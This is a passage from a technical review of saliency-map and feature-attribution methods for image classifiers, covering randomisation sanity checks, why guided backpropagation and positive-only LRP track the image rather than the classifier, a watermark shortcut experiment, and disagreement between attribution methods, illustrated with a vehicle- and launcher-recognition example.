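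- They put two small ImageNet pictures together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso's group of classes. After further training on these pairs, a network with 77% accuracy produced maps that lit up the espresso. A random network, and one that had not had the further training, produced maps that lit up both pictures.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the classifier in at least some settings, although it consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. It doesn't quite remove the doubt about the method, because the 2018 tests used the same centred digits and birds for every method, and plain gradient maps changed on them while guided backpropagation maps did not. Either gradients are more faithful, or something else makes them change more.

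### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that noise can also improve a method's score. They proved that among maps with given average values and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random dots. The first factor in the formula above then shrinks to $k_2/(v_A+v_B+k_2)$. For map values between 0 and 1, with variances of 0.04 and a typical $k_2$ of 0.0009, that is about 0.01. A method that put new random dots on every image would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, which may explain some of their success in the test. Binder and colleagues looked for an explanation because guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the weight test but beat gradients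 in tests that hide parts of the image.

They also showed that scrambling from the top down leaves much of the network's response intact, because the lower layers still filter the image as they were trained to. If those layers filter out a patch of grass, no layer above can respond to it, scrambled or not, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after. In VGG-16, another convolutional network, they kept the layers up to the twelfth and scrambled the rest with five different sets of random numbers. The LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish, and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant throughout.

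Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. According to a theorem in the same paper, if two groups of units are equally large and one has outputs at least ten times as strong as the other's, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger one in a randomly weighted unit above them.

Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When one layer of ResNet-34 was scrambled, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP maps barely changed, as they should if the classifier has barely changed.

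Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether scrambling has any effect on a method's maps, but can't rank the methods that do respond. The argument about surviving layers applies mainly to partial scrambling. It does little to explain guided backpropagation's 2018 results, because those maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

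### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces the effect of noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before making the comparison. It also randomises the model from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers remain to affect the layers above them. Gradient-based methods did markedly worse under this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

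Efficient MPRT does without similarity measures altogether. It draws one map $e$ from the trained network and one map $\hat e$ from a completely random network, and calculates how much more disordered the second is:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The software sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ from the share $p_i$ of values in each bin $i$. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after the network is randomised, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing in particular to explain, so its map should carry less information.

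Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. The ranking changed a lot between the original test and Efficient MPRT, with guided backpropagation moving above plain gradients and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first in every setting, and in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the random dots included as a control. The repaired tests were only a little more reliable than the original, scoring between 0.53 and 0.74 for consistency, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 to 0.69.

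All ten methods changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues count all of them, including guided backpropagation, as passing a yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided backpropagation failed on much the same principle. The field has no agreed threshold for how much a map must change to pass, which makes a yes-or-no test less decisive than it sounds.

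### Object detectors and transformers

The same difficulty appears in the tests Padmanabhan and colleagues ran on object detectors in 2023. They tried guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, and scored the maps on six visual criteria, such as whether a scrambled detector's map still resembled an edge drawing. EfficientDet-D0 scored the maximum of 7 with all four methods and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two integrated gradients methods but only 1 with the two guided ones. They concluded that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. But they used only 15 images, and part of the difference arises because guided backpropagation reduces to plain gradients in EfficientDet-D0. They also write in one place that every method passed, because every map changed, and in another that Faster R-CNN failed.

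Tests on Faster R-CNN also showed a fault in SSIM opposite to the one caused by noise. Scrambling covered the model's guided backpropagation maps with a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image, but SSIM still scored the maps as similar because the texture was the same.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, which resemble radar images more than photographs do. They judged that every method passed. For some objects, though, the maps from the detectors trained on true and shuffled labels differed only in texture and strength. In their printed examples, the peak values differ by a factor of more than a trillion, but a display that normalises each map would hide this difference from an operator.

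Tests on vision transformers have given mixed results. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that scrambling destroys its attention-based maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports visible changes for Grad-ECLIP, another method for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low rank correlations for maps from a transformer built to be interpretable. The first two papers each present a row of pictures as evidence.

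Studies with more measurements are less reassuring. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomised the weights in every layer of ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. The map from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original, the highest of the methods tested. The study also measured the routes that relevance takes back through the network's units to the pixels, and these had changed about as much as they could. Randomising the weights had therefore changed the calculation more than the final map showed.

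*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that test results for a small medical-image transformer depended on how similarity was measured. After full scrambling, the map built into the network had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, which suggests failure, but its rank correlation was negative, and its top tenth of pixels overlapped with the original top tenth by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector and compares directions, and two smooth maps without negative values point in nearly the same direction whatever their details. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5. Maps from RISE and from a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout also kept a cosine similarity close to 1. Maps from integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.63.

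Larger or pretrained models do not guarantee reliable saliency maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 classifiers, including two transformers pretrained on more than 14 million images. Pretraining typically made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently bring the highlights closer to the regions that annotators had marked.

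SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the 2018 label test, but the method did worse on a recent crop-disease classifier. In *FedXCrop* (2026), its rank correlation with the original map was still 0.75 after the classifier layer was randomised and 0.81 after one more block, compared with 0.39 and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad also hit the diseased spots on the leaves more often, so without the randomisation test it would have looked like the better method. The result fits the argument about noise, because averaging removes noise from gradient maps that would otherwise lower the similarity.

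Researchers have been slow to stop ranking methods by their similarity scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and calls the weight test a complementary diagnostic, but it still describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as the best.

### What a fail and a pass show

Failing the test is strong evidence against a saliency method if a correct map for the trained classifier would have to look different from a correct map for the scrambled one. Ordinary target images don't meet that condition. The classifier usually receives a cut-out with a single vehicle in the middle, much like an MNIST digit, and a random network may well respond more to the vehicle than to the road. A tester could meet the condition by borrowing the espresso-and-baboon design, putting two vehicles in each cut-out and training the classifier to label only one of them.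 If a method still gave the same map for both classifiers, it shouldn't be used to show operators what the classifier relied on, though it might still be useful for outlining vehicles.

If a saliency method fails the randomisation test on ordinary cut-outs, the cause could be either the method or the image. This makes little difference to the operator. If an untrained network would have produced the same highlighted patch on the same vehicle, the patch can't help distinguish a classifier that has learned about launchers from one that has learned nothing.

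Passing the tests shows much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey describe both tests as necessary but not sufficient, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, says the same of the weight test. A program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator, and painted the results over the image, would pass both tests easily. The tests also compare a working classifier with a ruined one, but the operator needs to tell the tube classifier from the bare-earth classifier, and both of those work. A method could pass both tests and still highlight the tube for either classifier.

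## Why some maps follow the image and not the classifier

Guided backpropagation produced the same outlines for a trained network and one with random weights. The cause is the arithmetic that carries the class score back to the pixels, and different methods fail at different steps.

### Edges in the gradient

At each position of a convolutional filter, the ReLU unit is either on, passing its number forward, or off. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for the simplest network of this kind, which has a single 3-by-3 filter $w$ and adds up the outputs of all its units:

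$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The filter weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In an evenly lit area, those units are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of units changes, so the gradient changes too.

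A single row of pixels with brightnesses 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 shows the effect. The filter takes each pixel and subtracts twice its right-hand neighbour. This gives 5 − 10 = −5 in the bright stretch and 1 − 2 = −1 in the dark stretch, so the units there are off. At the boundary it gives 5 − 2 = 3, so only that unit is on. The gradient is 1 at the last bright pixel, −2 at the first dark pixel and 0 everywhere else. The map therefore marks the boundary even though the filter is untrained.

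Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same thing happens in networks with many layers, but for plain gradients it largely doesn't. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that the plain gradient of a random network with many filters looks like noise. The results are compatible because the simple network adds up its units with equal weight, while in a realistic network the next layer multiplies them by positive and negative weights, so the contributions of many filters mostly cancel.

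Methods that multiply the gradient by each pixel's brightness put the image into the map. For a random linear classifier, which has no on-off units, the gradient is pure noise, but integrated gradients with a black baseline produces a noisy copy of the photograph.

### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation, by discarding negative signals, turns the saliency map of a random convolutional network from noise into an approximate copy of the input.

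Consider one small patch of the image and a large set of random filters. A filter's unit switches on only if the filter resembles the patch, meaning that multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up gives a positive total. On the way back, each active unit returns a copy of its own filter, multiplied by the signal that reached it from above. With the plain gradient about half of those signals are negative and the copies cancel. With guided backpropagation only positive signals remain, so the copies build up. For a patch $y$ and random filters $w$ whose weights have standard deviation $c$, the average active filter is

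$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\cdot \mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. For example, take a two-pixel patch (2, 1) and the eight filters that can be made from −1, 0 and 1, leaving out (0, 0). Four of them switch on: (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). They add up to (3, 1), which already has the brighter pixel on the correct side, and a larger set of random filters would bring the ratio closer to 2 to 1.

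The copying works well because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 filters are enough for an accurate copy if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In their experiments, a random convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units.

Training makes the map copy the image selectively, because learned filters ignore some kinds of patch, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and randomised the rest. The more convolutional layers they kept, the more of the background disappeared from the map. Once they had kept those layers, also keeping the trained weights of the fully connected layers, which turn the detected patterns into class scores, made almost no difference. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly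 so that the network labelled it a busby (a tall fur hat). The plain gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

This may also explain why Yona and Greenfeld found that guided backpropagation could distinguish the espresso from the baboon. Their network had been trained further on a task in which the baboon was irrelevant, so its convolutional layers could learn to filter the baboon out. On this account, a guided backpropagation map of a launcher shows which patches of the image get through the convolutional layers, regardless of the label the classifier then chooses.

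### Why relevance from different classes ends up in the same place

A popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back only positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that this rule gradually erases information about which class the map is supposed to explain.

At each layer, the software multiplies the list of relevance values by a matrix that holds each unit's share of the contributions. Under the positive-only rule, no number in the matrix is negative. Suppose a layer has two units, the relevance for class A starts on the first and the relevance for class B on the second, and every layer uses the matrix

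$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |
| 4 | (0.5008, 0.4992) | (0.4992, 0.5008) |

The two classes started with completely different values, and each layer divided the gap between them by five. After four layers, the gap would be too small to see on any colour scale.

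Real networks have a different matrix at every layer, but the outcome is similar. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of a long series of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of the form $c\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of numbers. If $v$ is the relevance that arrives from the last layers, the map is

$$(c\,\gamma^{\top})\,v = (\gamma^{\top}v)\;c$$

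The choice of class affects only $v$, and $\gamma^{\top}v$ is a single number. Normalising the map removes that number and leaves $c$. The software computes the matrices from the units' outputs for each image, so $c$ still varies between images. The map therefore depends on the image and the lower layers, and very little on the last layers, which decide the class.

Negative numbers can prevent this. If every layer used the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), then after four layers class A would be at about (−0.84, −0.54) and class B at about (0.54, −0.84), as far apart as when they started.

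In practice, changing the label barely changes the maps from methods that converge in this way. Sixt and colleagues drew maps of one photograph for the labels "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to 0.000371. They then compared maps for the correct label and a random label on 200 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

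The best evidence that the missing negative numbers cause the failure comes from DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the difference between an image and a baseline and lets positive and negative relevance mix. Its maps did not converge until Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing.

Developers of LRP have tried to fix the problem by using a signed rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to the class, but only by brightening or dimming whole areas, while the fine detail stayed the same. The change did not fix the problem on ResNet-50, where most of the convergence happens in the convolutional layers. Another method subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This brings out any small difference that remains but does not remove the convergence.

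Several common methods escape:

- Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients keep the network's negative weights in the calculation. So does LRP's basic rule.
- Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, so its signal never passes through the long series of layers below.
- Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, in the versions that only alter the image, pass nothing backwards. They read the score of the chosen class directly.

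### One map for two labels

A method that avoids matrix convergence may still give similar maps for different labels. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, drew maps for a network's first and second choices of label on photographs it had labelled correctly. They then tested whether the top 5% of pixels in the two maps typically overlapped by less than half. Grad-CAM failed this test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, it passed with the last convolutional layer but failed with the normalisation layer just after it, so the result depended on an engineer's choice that an operator would never see.

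CASE, a proposed remedy, removes from the gradient whatever the chosen class shares with the three classes the network most often confuses with it. CASE passed on all four networks. But the pixels it highlights aren't always the ones that matter most to the score. On VGG-19, blanking them lowered the network's confidence by 0.132 on average, while blanking those highlighted by LayerCAM, a rival method, lowered it by 0.154.

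*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a photograph of a dog for which the attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin argues that such matches are common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and criticises the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label, which hides the matches.

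Maps for two different labels can match and both be faithful. A classifier might use the same pixels to distinguish a launch tube from a crane's boom, and a correct map for either label would highlight them. The matching maps for the cat and the spaniel can't be defended this way, because the positive-only rule would have produced nearly the same map whatever the last layers had computed.

When the saliency maps for two labels match, they can't help an operator choose between the labels. In the radar example where the classifier narrowly ranked the BMP-2 above the BTR-70, the display could have shown a map for each. If both had highlighted the same part of the vehicle, the highlight would have been no reason to prefer the BMP-2. An operator who sees only the map for the top-ranked label can't tell whether the maps match.

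### The watermark experiment

Saliency maps became known largely for finding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the class in the training data but are not part of the object. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horse pictures, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in horse pictures than in others. They concluded that the map showed what the classifier relied on.

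Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, the watermark, a pale translucent logo, appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using different random splits of the data and starting weights.

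The networks with the shortcut relied on it. AUROC is the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Theirs was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The networks trained on evenly spread watermarks scored 0.89 on both tests.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and drew maps with five attribution methods. They measured how much importance the watermarked area received per pixel, compared with the whole image:

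$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean of } |M_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean of } |M_i| \text{ over all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. These are the results for cat pictures with the watermark added:

| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with watermark equally on both | Trained without watermarks |
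|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, small-constant rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, extra weight on positive contributions | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area received between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge filter gave the watermark 1.79.

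Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in this measure ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or an irrelevant mark during training explained only 2–3%. The maps assigned the watermark the most importance for networks trained without it. An engineer who took a highlighted watermark as evidence of a learned shortcut would have been wrong about two of the three groups of networks.

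Some of that highlighting may still be faithful. An unfamiliar watermark can disturb a network, and the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures carried one. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues tested whether importance tracks a feature's information about the label, not whether it tracks the feature's effect on the score. They did not measure how much adding the watermark changed each network's score. That measurement would have shown how much importance a faithful map should give the watermark.

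In another test, which is harder to dismiss, they reversed the brightness scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the small-constant LRP rule now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark, whereas before they had given it more. Integrated gradients did the same for both groups of networks trained with watermarks. Reversing the scale had moved the pale logo's pixel values towards zero, and these methods tend to give little importance to values near zero. The remaining two methods still highlighted the logo, as an edge filter would.

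A companion experiment on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles gave similar results for overall lightness. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel when the test picture was brighter, whether or not lightness had been a shortcut in training.

### How far the result extends

All the networks in the watermark experiment had the same small design, and Clark and colleagues used each method's default settings. They did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME. They also averaged the attributions without their signs, which could hide a real difference between the networks. For example, if four pixels of the logo have values of 1, −1, 1 and −1 in one network and all have values of 1 in another, the signed averages are 0 and 1, but the unsigned average is 1 for both.

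An earlier experiment that kept the signs for longer had a more encouraging result. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, took a collection of horse and zebra pictures, put watermarks on varying shares of the zebras, and trained a network on each version. They divided the test pictures into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and averaged the signed LRP values within each part before dropping the sign. Then they ranked the 12 parts. When 25% of the training zebras had a watermark, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, and adding watermarks to the test pictures changed accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. For the networks that depended most on the watermark, its rank was about 1.5 and accuracy changed by 50 points.

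Every test picture carried a watermark, so the watermark was equally conspicuous for all the networks and only their training differed. The attributions therefore did contain information about what each network had learned. But Hinns and Martens had to average over many pictures and compare networks to extract it, whereas an operator has one map from one network.

Methods that hide parts of the image may do better. *Hide and Seek* (2026) hides whole concepts and measures the effect on the output. As a shortcut became more common in the training data, the importance of the real concepts fell along with the model's accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. The watermark result for the older methods fits an earlier finding. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) found that, on artificial images, popular attribution methods often did no significantly better than edge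 detectors or random maps at finding the informative features.

### A vehicle on plain ground

Like the logo in the watermark experiment, a vehicle on a road, a runway or open desert usually has the sharpest edges in the cut-out, and it is often much brighter or darker than the ground around it. (Radar backgrounds are rarely so plain because of speckle.) A method that traces edges or copies the image will highlight the vehicle whether the classifier relies on the launch tube, the bare earth or nothing useful.

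Bare earth has the opposite problem because freshly cleared ground is smooth and has few edges. The maps most prone to these faults would therefore tend to leave it dark even if the score depended on it. These maps are then least likely to show the shortcut that the operator most needs to find.

Saliency maps can also depend on how the sensor's data are encoded. Thermal cameras can show hot objects as white or as black. Judging by the reversed-brightness test, two equally accurate classifiers, one trained on each version, could produce different maps of the same hot engine. With some methods, the engine might stand out in only one of the maps.

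Developers can roughly check for this problem by running an edge filter on the same cut-outs and comparing the result with the saliency map. If the edge filter gives the vehicle's pixels 3.0 times the average importance and the saliency map gives them 3.1 times, the highlight on the vehicle is about what the image alone would produce. The operator would then have no reason to take the highlight as a sign that the classifier had recognised a launcher. The map could still be faithful, since a classifier that recognises launch tubes has to use their edges.

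## Disagreement between attribution methods and limits proved for them

An engineer who runs two attribution methods on the same classifier and image will often get two different maps, even if both methods work exactly as designed. A made-up score shows how. Suppose the launcher score depends on a vehicle signal $v$ and a background signal $b$:

$$S = \min(1,\, 2v) + 0.5\,b$$

In this image both signals equal 1, so the score is 1.5. The vehicle term is at its maximum whenever $v$ is at least 0.5.

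| Method | Vehicle | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0 for both signals | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 0.5 for both signals | 0 | 0.25 |

All three calculations are correct. The gradient measures how a tiny change to the current scene would affect the score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 divides the rise in the score from a scene with neither signal between the two signals. With a baseline of 0.5, it starts from a dim version of the same scene, in which the vehicle has already added all it can to the score.

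On a normalised display, the gradient map and the map from the 0.5 baseline would look identical, with full red on the background and nothing on the vehicle. The map from the zero baseline would show full red on the vehicle. An operator could easily conclude from the zero-baseline map that the classifier had recognised the vehicle, and from either of the other two that it had ignored the vehicle.

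### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought that the raw values from different methods could not be compared, and looked instead at the top features, their order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction.

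Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement requires both conditions. The remaining two measures compare how the two explanations order a chosen set of features. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

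Suppose one map ranks the launch tube first, the cab second and the radar shadow third, with only the shadow counting against the label. Another ranks the tube first, the shadow second and the cab third, with both the shadow and the cab counting against it. Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. The most important difference is that the cab supports the label in one map and counts against it in the other, and a single-colour overlay would hide this.

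The study compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampled version of SHAP), gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The results varied with the type of data:

- Tables. One neural network predicted a risk category from seven facts about a criminal defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for at least some defendants. Gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but there was strong disagreement between these two groups. The formulas would lead one to expect this, since only gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the size of the input.
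- Text. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- Images. On a photograph classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods did about as badly.

The agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weaker evidence of their faithfulness than it appears. Both hide the same regions of the image and fit a linear model to the resulting scores, and Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME with a particular weighting. Methods this similar would probably agree even if hiding regions were a poor way to explain the classifier. An image also contains far fewer regions than pixels, which leaves fewer values on which the two explanations could differ.

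### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the defendant-risk network. The participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time.

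About a third of the participants' reasons were unrelated to the explanations they were shown and instead cited a method's theory, its stability or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

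People who choose between explanations by intuition pick the more plausible one. Given two conflicting maps of the bare-earth classifier, an engineer would probably keep the one that highlighted the launch tube and discard the one that revealed the fault. The study used tables with seven features, though, so image analysts might choose differently.

### Different questions, different answers

Some researchers reply that the methods ought to disagree, because they answer different questions. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on the defendant data and argue that it comes mainly from how each method measures an effect. To show this, they trained a network on made-up data with a known formula:

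$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

$X_1$ averaged 0 and $X_2$ averaged 2. The gradient for $X_2$ was always close to 1, since each extra unit of $X_2$ adds one unit to $Y$. The average integrated gradients attribution for $X_2$ was about 2 with a baseline of zero, and about 0 when the baseline was the average of each feature.

The choice of baseline can therefore reverse a ranking. In an example with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, if the network has learned the formula exactly, a zero baseline gives $X_2$ twice as much credit as $X_1$. The average baseline still gives $X_1$ a credit of 1 but gives $X_2$ none. Across many examples, though, the credits $X_2$ gets under the two baselines are perfectly correlated, because they always differ by 2. Measures based on ranks within one example do not capture this agreement.

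Sarpong and Commey turn the argument into a rule. A disagreement between two methods is informative about the model, they write, only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, a way of altering the input, and a definition of the score when a feature is absent. They suggest a series of checks before anyone reports a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same score and use the same features, such as pixels or regions.
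2. Compare their baselines and their rules for removing a feature.
3. Run each method again with more samples or steps, to find out how much of the difference is approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything so far matches.

These checks would prevent many false alarms, but the rule goes slightly too far, because comparing two methods that disagree can reveal a fact about the classifier. In the opening example, the vehicle has a gradient of 0 and an integrated gradients value of 1 from the zero baseline. Someone who knows both formulas can work out from these values that the score rose with the vehicle signal and then levelled off.

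An operator with two normalised overlays can't make that deduction. Operators are likely to assume that every overlay shows what the classifier relied on. A display could label each map with what it measures and which baseline it uses, but the operator would still have to know how the baseline affects the map.

### Averaging maps and training for agreement

Averaging the maps from several methods doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the resulting ranking depends on which methods the engineer includes. Averaging the raw values in the opening example gives 0.33 for the vehicle and 0.42 for the background. If the engineer adds an occlusion map, made by replacing each signal with 0, its values of 1 and 0.5 change the averages to 0.50 and 0.44. The vehicle now comes first, although the classifier hasn't changed. The average is also neither a rate of change nor a share of the score. Averaging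 makes more sense for repeated estimates of the same quantity, such as several runs of SHAP with different random samples.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead trained the model itself so that the methods would agree. Their training program minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, D$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $D$ is larger when gradients and integrated gradients are less correlated, in both their values and their ranks. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement.

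With $\lambda$ at 0.5, gradients and integrated gradients ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order on a set of housing data, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. On a set of electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. All three datasets were tables, and the networks were small.

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest a reason for the gain. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, so a network can easily make that average match the gradient at the end by keeping the gradient constant along the path. This pushes the network towards a linear model. If it became fully linear, the maps might well become more faithful too, because a linear model has no plateaus or interactions for the methods to treat differently.

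Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they are faithful to the classifier. An edge filter and guided backpropagation can agree closely on the outline of a launcher, whether the classifier relies on the tube or the bare earth. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable. Training for consensus also produces a new classifier, so an operator can't use it to learn what the existing one relied on.

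### Equally accurate classifiers with different maps

Maps from the same method can also change when developers retrain the classifier, because training is partly random. The program starts from random weights, shows the images in a random order, and often switches off random units at each step (dropout). Researchers call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect.

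Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in these random choices. Accuracy hardly varied. In one group trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the average was 86.7% and the standard deviation was 0.4 points. For pairs of networks that gave an image the same label, they measured how much the most important pixels overlapped, identifying those pixels with gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. They conclude that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features, but caution that low overlap is not conclusive evidence of this.

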